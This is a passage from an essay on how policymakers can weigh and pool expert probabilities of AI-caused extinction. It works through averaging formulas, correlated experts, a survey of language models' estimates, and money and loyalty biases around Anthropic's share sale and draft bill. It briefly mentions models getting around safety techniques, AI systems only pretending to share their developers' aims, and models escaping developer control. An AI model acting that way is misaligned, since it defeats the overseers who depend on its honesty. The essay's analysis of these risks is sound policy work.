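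The concerned participants also gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the skeptics doubted were much use for predicting the future. The study can't show how common each view is, because it had only 22 participants, whom the institute chose because they disagreed. But it suggests that an official who adopts either group's probability also adopts its view of how far to trust theory, and neither group's credentials show that its view is right.

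### Judging the witnesses and the arguments

Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic about what laypeople can do. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with a basic education and access to the internet can work out which scientists to believe about global warming. They need to use public information to check whether each speaker has done research in the relevant field, has been honest and free of conflicts of interest, and responds to criticism instead of repeating claims that others have refuted. Then they need to find out whether the qualified people agree.

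On global warming, an official can rely mostly on Anderson's last step, checking for consensus, because qualified scientists overwhelmingly agree. There is no such agreement about extinction from AI. An official who applied Anderson's criteria could rule out speakers who have no relevant expertise or who misrepresent their opponents, and would still be left with Hinton and LeCun, who disagree. The criteria work better on narrower claims. For example, a committee could find out whether alignment researchers agree that nobody has a tested plan for controlling a superintelligence.

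When qualified people disagree, an official has more reason to look at the arguments herself. Timothy Gowers, a mathematician and Fields medalist, describes doing this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he didn't know how worried to be, not because he considered himself an expert. He describes a debate like this one as having layers. The bottom layer contains the objections people have when they first think about the subject, the next contains the standard replies, and further layers contain replies to those.

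Gowers admits that until recently his own arguments came from the bottom layer. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people warning of extinction, and his main argument was that an AI couldn't want to kill anyone unless it had wants. The recording was never released, and Gowers thinks this was probably because his arguments didn't interest Yudkowsky. He wants people who dismiss the risk for bottom-layer reasons to realize that those reasons have answers, and that they need to respond to those answers. He isn't trying to persuade readers of any particular probability.

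An official doesn't need Gowers's mathematical ability to follow an argument through two or three layers of objections. Doing so gives her the kind of evidence Goldman recommends, because she can see which side runs out of replies. But it may not give her a probability. Gowers remained very uncertain even after reading a good deal. He also admits he had avoided the subject because he feared the moral responsibilities he would face if convinced. Officials have similar reasons to avoid it, so forming their own view doesn't protect them from bias.

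An official has less reason to defer to an expert's probability once she has read the arguments behind it. Someone who hasn't read them can treat Hubinger's 10% as a rough guide to their strength. An official who has read them and settled on 5% has already taken into account most of what persuaded him. She shouldn't raise her estimate again just because he finds the same arguments convincing, unless he has seen evidence that she hasn't or she has reason to think he weighs evidence better than she does.

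## How should several experts' probabilities be combined?

An official who has heard several witnesses may have no good reason to defer to one over the others. She can instead pool their probabilities, which means combining them into one. Statisticians have proposed many formulas for this, and the formulas give very different results when experts disagree as widely as they do about AI.

Suppose five experts put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. Answers to the published surveys vary even more widely.

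### Three averages of the same five estimates

The arithmetic mean is the sum of the probabilities divided by the number of experts:

(0.1% + 1% + 5% + 10% + 50%) / 5 ≈ 13.2%

The median is 5%. The geometric mean of odds takes more steps. The official converts each probability into odds, multiplies the n odds together and takes the nth root:

pooled odds = (odds₁ × odds₂ × … × oddsₙ)^(1/n)

The five experts' odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. Their product is about 0.000000059, and the fifth root of that is 0.0358, which corresponds to a probability of about 3.5%.

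The arithmetic mean is therefore almost four times the geometric mean of odds. The table shows how each average changes when one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Change to the panel | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| Lowest estimate falls from 0.1% to one in a million | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| Highest estimate rises from 50% to 99% | 23.0% | 5% | 8.2% |

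Dividing the lowest expert's probability by a thousand barely moves the arithmetic mean, because that probability falls by only a tenth of a percentage point. The geometric mean depends on ratios, so it falls by almost three-quarters. If that expert answered exactly 0%, the geometric mean would be zero whatever the other four believed. The median stays at 5% in every row, which prevents one eccentric answer from distorting it but also means it can miss something important that only one expert knows.

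### What each rule preserves

Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, reviewed the rules available at the time, both for groups that want to form a shared belief and for decision-makers who consult experts. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, compared the main rules by working out which plausible requirements each one meets.

One requirement, unanimity, is that if the experts agree about everything, the pooled opinion is the one they share. Another is that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the experts' probabilities for that event. When there are more than two possible outcomes, weighted or unweighted arithmetic means are the only rules that meet both requirements and always give consistent probabilities. With an arithmetic mean, nobody can change the pooled probability of extinction by adding other outcomes to the list,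 as long as the experts' own answers stay the same.

Medians for different outcomes may not add up to 100%. Suppose three experts divide 100% among extinction, permanent loss of control, and neither. The first answers 1%, 10% and 89%, the second 10%, 1% and 89%, and the third 10%, 10% and 80%. The medians are 10%, 10% and 89%, which add up to 109%.

The arithmetic mean has a different weakness, which is that the result can depend on whether new evidence arrives before or after the averaging. If two experts put doom at 1% and 50%, an official who averages them gets 25.5%. A new fact that is three times as likely if doom is coming as if it isn't then raises her figure to 51%. If the experts learn the fact before she averages, they move to 2.9% and 75%, and their average is 39%. The geometric mean of odds gives 23% in either order, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. Dietrich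 and List point out that without it, someone could influence the result by choosing when to disclose information. For example, a company with a worrying test result could hold it back until a panel had reported.

Pooling gets harder when experts know about different things, as AI researchers and security specialists do. An official might want to give each group more weight on its own subject, but Dietrich and List show that averaging with different weights for different events can produce inconsistent probabilities. She can avoid this by pooling the probabilities for each step of the argument separately and multiplying the results, but may then reach a conclusion that none of her experts accepts.

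Suppose an AI researcher sees an 80% chance that someone builds superintelligence and a 10% chance that it then escapes control, while a security specialist puts these chances at 10% and 80%. Both put the total risk at 8%. Averaging their figures for each step and multiplying the averages gives 45% × 45%, or about 20%. Using each expert's figure for their own field gives 80% × 80%, or 64%. That is the right answer if neither expert knows anything useful about the other's field, but an official should be very sure of this before using 64% when both experts put the total risk at 8%.

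Dietrich and List conclude that the arithmetic mean can be justified as fair, because it represents everyone's opinion, but not as the best use of the evidence. To make the best use of evidence, they favor geometric averaging when the experts share the same information and multiplication when each has private information.

### Weighting experts by performance

Another option is to give more weight to experts who have shown that they judge uncertainty well. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, developed the best-known method. Experts answer "seed" questions along with the questions of interest. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them. For each question, experts give a low value that they think the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to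 fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

The analyst then gives each expert two scores. The calibration score is the probability of a pattern of hits and misses at least as bad as the expert's if the stated chances were correct. The information score is higher for narrower ranges, since anyone can avoid misses by making the ranges very wide. Each expert's weight is proportional to

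calibration × information

and an expert whose calibration falls below a cutoff gets no weight at all. The pooled answer is the weighted arithmetic mean.

The weights can differ greatly. Suppose there are ten seed questions. If all ten true values fall inside one expert's ranges, five above the expert's middle values and five below, that expert's calibration score is about 0.55. If another expert's ranges miss six of the true values, three above and three below, and the other four are split evenly around the middle values, that expert's score is about 0.002, roughly 300 times lower.

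Good seed questions are hard to find for AI risk. The closest to a usable set are the 2022 tournament's resolved questions, on which AI experts did better about AI and superforecasters did better about green technology. If the better-performing group got three times the weight of the other, using the questions about AI tests would combine the AI experts' 3% estimate of extinction risk and the superforecasters' 0.38% into 2.3%, while using the green technology questions would give 1.0%. The AI questions look more relevant, but the choice of seed questions would partly determine the combined estimate.

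### When the answer should be more extreme than the average

If several experts reach similar conclusions from different evidence, the pooled probability can reasonably be more extreme than any of theirs. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2015) gives a simple example. A basket contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone picks one at random, and two forecasters each see one flip of it come up heads. Each should think there is a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. If they saw the same flip, the pooled answer is also 2/3. If they saw different flips, the coin has come up heads twice, and the pooled answer is 4/5. An official who hears only "2/3" from both can't tell whether the right answer is 2/3 or 4/5.

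Extremizing means pushing an average forecast closer to 0 or 1. One method multiplies the logarithm of the pooled odds by a factor fitted to questions with known outcomes. *Aggregating forecasts*, a forum post on such methods, estimates that the best factor is between 1.161 and 3.921. The lowest factor turns the five AI experts' pooled probability of 3.5% into 2.1%, and the highest turns it into about one in 470,000.

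That range is too wide to be useful unless we know roughly how much the experts' evidence overlaps. Satopää and colleagues expect more extremizing to help when forecasters are numerous, expert and diverse, and less when they collaborate, share sources or face a difficult problem. Researchers who study AI risk read one another's work and face an extremely difficult problem, so there is little case for a large extremizing factor.

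Extremizing away from 50% could also push the estimate in the wrong direction. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) argues that how extreme a forecast is depends on its distance from the base rate, the probability everyone would give before seeing any particular evidence, rather than from 50%. If it rains in Phoenix on 10% of days, a forecast of 40% is more extreme than one of 30%, although it is closer to 50%. Each expert's forecast already includes the base rate, so an average counts it several times and stays too close to it. When experts have separate evidence, the official should usually correct for this by moving the average away from the base rate. Shared evidence shrinks the correction and can even reverse it.

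For two experts who start from the same base rate and then see entirely separate evidence, the calculation is

pooled odds = odds₁ × odds₂ / base-rate odds

Suppose two experts both say 5%. If they started from 1%, each has found evidence that raises the risk, and combining their evidence gives 21.5%. If they started from 20%, each has found reassuring evidence, and combining it gives 1.1%. Experts don't agree on a base rate for extinction from AI because they don't agree on a reference class. Pushing a 5% average towards zero assumes that the experts started well above 5%, and some of them probably didn't.

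Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, compare splitting the difference with multiplying odds from a starting point of 50%. Splitting the difference between opinions of 40% and 80% gives 60%, while multiplying gives about 73%. Multiplying has the advantage that the result doesn't depend on the order in which someone consults other people. An official who starts at 1% and splits the difference with each witness in turn will end at 2.8% if she hears 10% and then 0.1%, but at 5.3% if she hears them in the reverse order. She should collect all the estimates before she combines any of them.

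### How many independent experts is a panel worth?

Surveys of thousands of people look more authoritative than small panels, but the extra people may add very little. Each expert's error has a part that the others share, for example because they all rely on the same flawed argument, and a part that is the expert's own. Averaging cancels much of the individual part and leaves the shared part as large as before. If the experts are equally accurate, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is r, then n of them are worth

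n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. At a correlation of 0.3, 100 experts are worth 100 / 30.7, or about three.

| Number of experts | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 2,778 (the size of the 2023 survey of AI researchers) | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

A group of experts whose errors have pairwise correlation r can't be worth more than 1/r independent experts, however large the group is. Clemen and Winkler (1985) studied limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called the upper bounds "remarkably low".

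Nobody can measure r for forecasts of extinction, because that would require knowing how wrong each expert is. Close agreement doesn't show that r is low, since a shared error also makes people agree. But an official can use the formula without knowing r exactly. If r is 0.3, 50 AI researchers provide as much information as 3.2 independent experts. Adding 50 more AI researchers raises that number to only 3.3. Adding 50 people from another field raises it to 6.4 if their errors are equally correlated with each other but unrelated to the researchers' errors. The errors of real fields are never completely unrelated, but an official who can hear only a few more witnesses should look for people who have learned about the subject in a different way.

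### Counting the same evidence twice

Dependence does more damage when experts defer to one another and the official doesn't know it. Suppose two researchers and an official all start with a 1% probability of doom, or odds of 1 to 99. Each researcher then finds a separate piece of evidence that triples the odds. Together, they multiply the odds by nine, which gives 8.3%. The official tries to work this out from the researchers' answers. For each researcher, she multiplies her odds by the factor by which that researcher's odds have risen.

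| What happened before they answered | Researchers' answers | Official's result |
|---|---|---|
| Neither heard the other's view | 2.9% and 2.9% | 8.3% |
| One heard the other's view and took it into account | 8.3% and 2.9% | 21.4% |
| Each heard the other's original view and took it into account | 8.3% and 8.3% | 45% |

The evidence is the same in all three rows, and the researchers make no mistakes. In the last row, the official counts each piece of evidence twice. A simple average would be right there, because both researchers have already combined everything they know, but too low in the other two.

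An official therefore needs to know what the experts had heard before they answered. She can ask each of them to write down a probability before and after any discussion. The first answers show how many experts reached a similar view independently, while the second benefit from what they learned from one another. This is difficult to do with opinions posted on social media. Evan Hubinger, for example, posted his estimate in reply to Jacob Coxon, and lawmakers could not tell how independently the two had formed their views.

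### When 241 language models agree

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, November 2026) reports an extreme case of agreement without independence. Kauk gave 241 language models from 33 developers the general extinction question from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, word for word. The models' median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among the 1,321 researchers who had answered the same question, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

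The 241 models gave an average probability of 10.2%. Kauk thinks their answers are unlikely to be independent judgments and probably reflect the models' training data, including published polls of experts, and developers' choices in aligning them. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, researchers, forecasters or similar sources. Treating the models as independent experts would give the average a margin of error of about 0.6 percentage points. But if the correlation between their errors were 0.9, all 241 together would provide only as much information as 1.1 independent experts.

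Newer models agreed with one another more closely than older ones did, but they didn't give higher estimates. They may agree more because they are approaching the truth, but Kauk points out that it may also be because they share more training data or have similar alignment methods.

Copying less easily explains why more expensive models gave higher estimates, rising for a typical model from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Expensive models tend to be more capable, so they may have a better idea of what AI systems can do. Or they may have absorbed more of what worried researchers have written. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

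Until someone does that, an official shouldn't add the models' 10% to the human estimates as further evidence. People might also ask a chatbot about the risk, hear 10% and repeat it in the next survey, which would then count the old polls again as new opinions.

### Recording what experts don't know

Every rule so far starts from a single probability per expert, which doesn't show how much evidence the expert has. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026), a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes recording ignorance separately. Lohn's example is a die with three visible sides, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden sides. Judging by the visible sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, and as many as four might.

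For an AI catastrophe, Lohn replaces the single probability with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). From these he calculates

Belief = C
Plausibility = C + I
probability = C / (C + N)

For the die, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6, so Belief in a star is 1/6 and its Plausibility is 4/6. An expert with C = 0.25 and N = 0.75 would give a catastrophe a probability of 25%, and so would one with C = 0.001, N = 0.003 and I = 0.996, although the first claims to know everything relevant and the second almost nothing.

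Lohn shows how much this matters with two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in catastrophe. The combined result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean. If they are ignorance, neither expert has any evidence against catastrophe, and the combined Belief is everything except the case where both are ignorant:

1 − 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.32

If the remainders are certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the experts partly contradict each other. The products of their numbers are:

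- both for catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03
- both against: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68
- in conflict: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29

Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest, so Belief is 0.03 / 0.71 = 0.042. Yager's rule treats the conflict as ignorance, so Belief stays at 0.03.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Treatment of conflict | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
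| Ignorance | There is none | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Discard it (Dempster) | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Count it as ignorance (Yager) | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The combined Belief can therefore differ by a factor of more than ten for the same pair of opening numbers, so an analyst who guesses what the experts meant by the rest determines much of the answer. The 0.042 also assumes a starting point of 50%, because it equals the result of multiplying the experts' odds from there. If both had started from 1% and found separate evidence, their 15% and 20% would imply a probability of 81%.

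Dempster's and Yager's rules both assume that the experts are independent. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric average of their values for each of C, N and I.

Lohn concedes that there are many ways to combine these numbers, that none is always best, and that some lead to paradoxical results. Lohn also concedes that experts who can't justify a probability of extinction will struggle to put a number on their ignorance too, and that their answers might even be less accurate than ordinary probabilities, which analysts have had more practice estimating. But Lohn replies that the main reason for the change is to think and communicate more clearly about risk, not to improve accuracy.

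But the terms could cause new confusion. A Plausibility of 0.997 means only that there is almost no evidence against a catastrophe, but many people would take it to mean that a catastrophe is nearly certain. Lohn expects that high ignorance may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" and lead to more aggressive policy.

His practical advice avoids most of these problems because it doesn't require combining anything. He suggests that officials keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Geoffrey Hinton has already come close to answering these questions by saying he is confident only that the chance of a takeover is between 1% and 99%. The extra questions could also show where two camps disagree. Lohn points out that the skeptics and the concerned group in the 2023 adversarial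 collaboration could in theory have had identical Belief in catastrophe and differed only over the evidence against it. Nobody asked them, but he doubts that this was the case, given the arguments each side made.

### What a pooled figure can tell an official

If an official thinks exactly one of the five experts is right, and each is equally likely to be the one, her own probability should be the arithmetic mean, 13.2%. About three-quarters of that figure comes from the expert who said 50%. If she gives this expert a one-in-twenty chance of being right and divides the rest equally among the other four, her probability falls to 6.3%. Because the result depends so much on the most worried expert, her best use of a hearing would be to question that expert. She could learn this from the five separate estimates but not from their average alone.

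Pooled figures are better at showing change. If the same panel answers the same question every year and the median rises from 5% to 8%, something has probably changed the experts' minds. A constant bias affects both figures, so the direction of change can be informative even if neither figure is accurate.

An average is least helpful when experts fall into separate camps. The two groups in the adversarial collaboration had final medians of 20% and 0.12%. The arithmetic mean of these is about 10%, and the geometric mean of their odds corresponds to 1.7%, but neither number describes what either group typically believed. An official would learn far more from evidence about which group is right than from a better averaging method.

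## Do money, careers and group loyalty distort the estimates?

When experts' estimates are as far apart as 20% and 0.12%, each side often attributes the other's estimates to its motives. Skeptics accuse worried researchers of advertising their employers' products or repeating what their friends believe. Worried researchers reply that the AI industry has every reason to keep people calm. These accusations involve money, careers and group loyalty, and each of these can push a stated probability up or down.

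| Influence | Why it might raise a number | Why it might lower a number |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Investors may take danger as a sign of powerful technology | Warnings may bring regulation, lawsuits and lost contracts |
| Career and funding | Safety researchers' jobs and grants depend on the problem looking serious | Staff may fear their employer, and academics may want industry grants |
| Group membership | Colleagues may respect people who take extinction seriously | Colleagues may regard talk of extinction as science fiction |

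Most prominent speakers are under several of these influences at once. Evan Hubinger works for a company that was preparing to sell shares, and his job exists because alignment is unsolved. On the other side, Yann LeCun worked for Meta for over a decade. He then founded a company developing an alternative to today's language models, so he gains if investors doubt those models will become superintelligent.

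### Does danger sell?

Critics often accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger to make their products look powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI, and saying it could end civilization makes it sound powerful enough to justify the investment. Richard Seymour makes a similar case in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), borrowing Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Seymour doesn't doubt that Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, believe what they say. But he thinks the risk also gives people at Anthropic a reason to keep building, because they can argue that someone less careful would otherwise get there first.

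According to 凤凰网's *AI公司频频警告人类末日，真担忧还是另一种炫技？* (2026), a Chinese summary of the discussion, TechCrunch editor Kirsten Korosec suggested that investors may even pay more for a company whose software seems dangerous. Her colleague Sean O'Kane said the recent incidents looked more like companies failing to control their own models than like polished publicity.

The charge of bias doesn't require anyone to lie, which makes it more plausible but also weaker. A warning can raise a company's value without overestimating the risk. The benefit distorts the estimate only if it changes what people say or believe, or whom the company hires. At Anthropic, hiring is the most likely route. Dario Amodei told Fortune that there were "synergies" between safety work and selling to businesses, because "Businesses value trust and reliability." A company that profits from a reputation for caution will tend to recruit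 cautious people, and some of them will have a high p(doom).

But being known for reliability is very different from being known for building something that might kill people. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. If warnings of extinction help to sell AI, they probably sell it to investors rather than to the people who see those commercials.

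The timing of Coxon's resignation is weak evidence that anyone planned it around Anthropic's share sale. Coxon resigned on 8 September, Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, and it sold shares to the public in November. But Anthropic (2026) had announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of the prospectus. Any warning in the next five months would have come shortly before the sale, and Anthropic's staff have been warning about AI for years. Another of its researchers, Mrinank Sharma, resigned with a similar message in February, before the company submitted the draft.

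State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) gives a better reason to doubt that anyone staged the warnings. Banks preparing a share sale try to keep a company's staff quiet, and none would want the head of alignment science to announce that there is no plan for superintelligence. Anthropic had not officially responded when the article appeared, the day after Coxon resigned, which suggests that the posts surprised the company.

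After the sale, Nitzberg (2026), in *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations*, reported that the company's shares rose sharply on 30 November, the day Amodei shared an essay calling for significant federal regulation. This is one sign that investors don't mind talk of safety, but one day's trading can't show why the shares rose, and investors may like regulation for reasons unrelated to extinction.

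The theory that fear of extinction is good marketing for Anthropic also does not easily explain why some worried people attack the company. The Center for AI Safety organized the best-known public statement on extinction risk in 2023. On 18 November 2026, just before the share sale, it signed another statement accusing Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI that the company itself warns about, according to the center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

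### Does fear win favorable rules?

A second version of the charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains rules that serve its own interests. In the usual story, a large AI company frightens lawmakers into adopting expensive requirements that smaller rivals can't meet.

The best evidence about what Anthropic wants is a draft bill it circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes its terms. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, and involved either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other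 agency could suspend the model. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

Safety advocates complained that this was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that evaluators who needed no license would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part on state laws.

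These terms fit a kind of capture in which a company uses its reputation for caution to obtain mild national rules that replace stricter state ones. They don't fit the usual story, because critics objected that the rules were too light, and light rules do little to keep out smaller rivals. Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, sees a similar pattern in California, where Anthropic opposed the safety bill SB 1047 and later endorsed the much weaker SB 53. Lansing leaves out that, after legislators amended SB 1047, Amodei wrote to the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs.

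A high p(doom) weakens a company's case for mild rules. A senator who believed Hubinger's "more than 10%" would have good reason to reject a bill that required the government to wait for imminent harm and then go to court. Anthropic's leaders may not share Hubinger's estimate, commercial interests may have shaped the bill, or the leaders may have thought nothing stronger could pass. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said that the draft put ideas the company had promoted for months into legislative language and left out some things it would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes and rejects this defense, arguing that a bill a company circulates becomes the starting point for negotiation. A committee could ask Anthropic's executives for their own probabilities and then ask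 why they proposed these rules.

### When a warning costs the speaker something

American courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they admit some that were so damaging to the speaker that a reasonable person would have made them only if they were true. Coxon's warning is partly like this. He told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and might gain if customers moved there from Anthropic. But he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, which is unlikely to help either of them.

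Daniel Kokotajlo took a larger financial risk in 2024 when he left OpenAI without signing an agreement never to criticize the company. He expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Other departing staff had signed, so the episode also shows how money can suppress warnings. OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares without signing.

We can use the same method as for deference to work out how much extra weight such a statement deserves. Suppose again that a person in Hubinger's job would have a 60% chance of putting the risk at 10% or more if doom were coming, and a 20% chance if it weren't. Suppose also that 30% of the people who believe the risk is that high would say so publicly. The weight then depends on how many people would say so without believing it.

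| Chance that a non-believer says it anyway | How much likelier the statement is if doom is coming | Official's new probability, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 times | 2.9% |
| 1% (saying it is costly) | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| 15% (saying it is profitable) | 1.3 times | 1.3% |
| 30% (people say it whatever they believe) | Equally likely | 1% |

In the third row, for example, the probability of the statement is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 24% if doom is coming, and 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 18% if it isn't.

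A suspicion of bad faith can therefore remove nearly all the value of a warning, and a costly sacrifice can restore it. But even if this official were certain that the speaker was sincere, the official's estimate would rise only to 2.9%, because the sacrifice is evidence of what the speaker believes, and sincere people are often wrong. Interests can also shape what people believe, and giving up shares wouldn't correct that. If working at a safety-minded company made 40% of people believe the risk was high even in a world where it wasn't, the ratio would fall from 3 to 1.5 without anybody being dishonest.

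It is much harder to say whether Hubinger spoke against his interest, because he stayed at Anthropic. The company told investors that its positions on safety could lead to investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*. President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after it refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute shows that a cautious policy can hurt a company's business, but it wasn't about extinction.

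Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that Samuel Marks, the other Anthropic team lead who supported Coxon, wrote that concern generally rose with seniority. Senior staff usually own more shares, so their concern deserves extra weight if warnings lower the share price and less if warnings raise it. Nobody has measured which effect warnings have, and it may differ between a vague warning that makes the technology sound impressive and a plain admission that there is no plan. Hubinger's post contained both, though the admission sounds much more costly to shareholders.

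The same reasoning applies to reassuring statements. An executive with a large shareholding stands to gain from saying that AI is safe, so the statement is weak evidence. A safety researcher who said that the risk is small would deserve more attention, because their grants depend on the problem.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares in the United States can be sued if its registration statement misstates an important fact or omits one that investors need to avoid being misled. A post on X carries much less legal risk. If staff exaggerate the danger of AI in public, the company's registration statement should describe that danger in less alarming terms.

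The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing shows little about how dangerous the company thinks AI is. Lawyers write long lists of risks because investors can't easily sue over a risk that the company described. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, put the section at 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's filing. But the risk section for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company that poses no comparable threat to humanity, ran to 50,400 words.

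*Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers and users lacked appropriate safeguards. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports this alongside Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%. The quoted sentence gives no probability or date. It also attributes the concern to unnamed people, whereas Hubinger had written that "we really do earnestly believe" it.

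The sentence would be true whether Anthropic's leaders thought the risk was 0.01% or 60%, so it neither supports nor contradicts Hubinger's number. Legal liability doesn't help much here, because a p(doom) is an opinion. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out wrong, although it can still mislead investors if the company hides the basis for it.

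Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down the danger to sound like a normal business. This is some evidence against the theory that AI companies talk about extinction as marketing, since a company that expected such talk to impress investors would probably have emphasized it in its prospectus. But lawyers might have insisted on cautious language anyway.

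Other parts of the filing are more useful to an official than the sentence about humanity, because they describe things that outsiders could check. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result." It called its safeguards against misuse and misbehavior "incomplete". Mowshowitz also reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement, which Hubinger said he feared, the core of the business plan. The filing, which Anthropic made under legal liability, therefore supports several of the reasons behind the 10% estimate but doesn't include the estimate itself.

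### Grants, jobs and a shared culture

Many people who study AI risk have never owned shares in an AI company, but their salaries can also give them a financial stake in their conclusions. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field and mostly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded safety research groups, university programs and training for new researchers. A young researcher who concludes that the risk is negligible may have to look for work elsewhere. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so philanthropy and commercial interests are not fully separate.

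The funding has not produced uniform results, however. Open Philanthropy supported both AI Impacts, which obtained the 5% median from AI researchers, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which published the superforecasters' 0.38%. In 2023 it also held an essay contest for arguments that might change its views on AI risk, and one of the winning essays argued that deceptive alignment, in which an AI only pretends to share its developers' aims, is less than 1% likely by default. Open Philanthropy was evidently not looking only for alarming answers. Its choice of questions could still matter, because that choice determines which risks get a large research community.

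Industry money is larger, and much of it goes toward promoting less alarm about AI. AI companies employ many of the best-known researchers and fund a good deal of academic work. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Such spending makes skeptical scientists easier for the public to hear, but it doesn't show that any of them changed an estimate for money. Anthropic also finances political groups and told investors that it expects to continue.

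Group loyalty may have a stronger effect than either kind of money, since people rarely notice it. In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied four places where the field produces and spreads its beliefs: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that communities interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single one whose recruitment and research reinforce each other. Someone might come across the idea of AI doom on a forum, get career advice from people who share it, win a prize for writing about it, and then work for an organization whose staff came by the same route.

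This helps explain why so many estimates from the field are similar. The study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure whether the culture raises people's estimates, for example from 2% to 10%. A close community can also form around a real danger. Climate scientists and epidemiologists share training, conferences and funders too.

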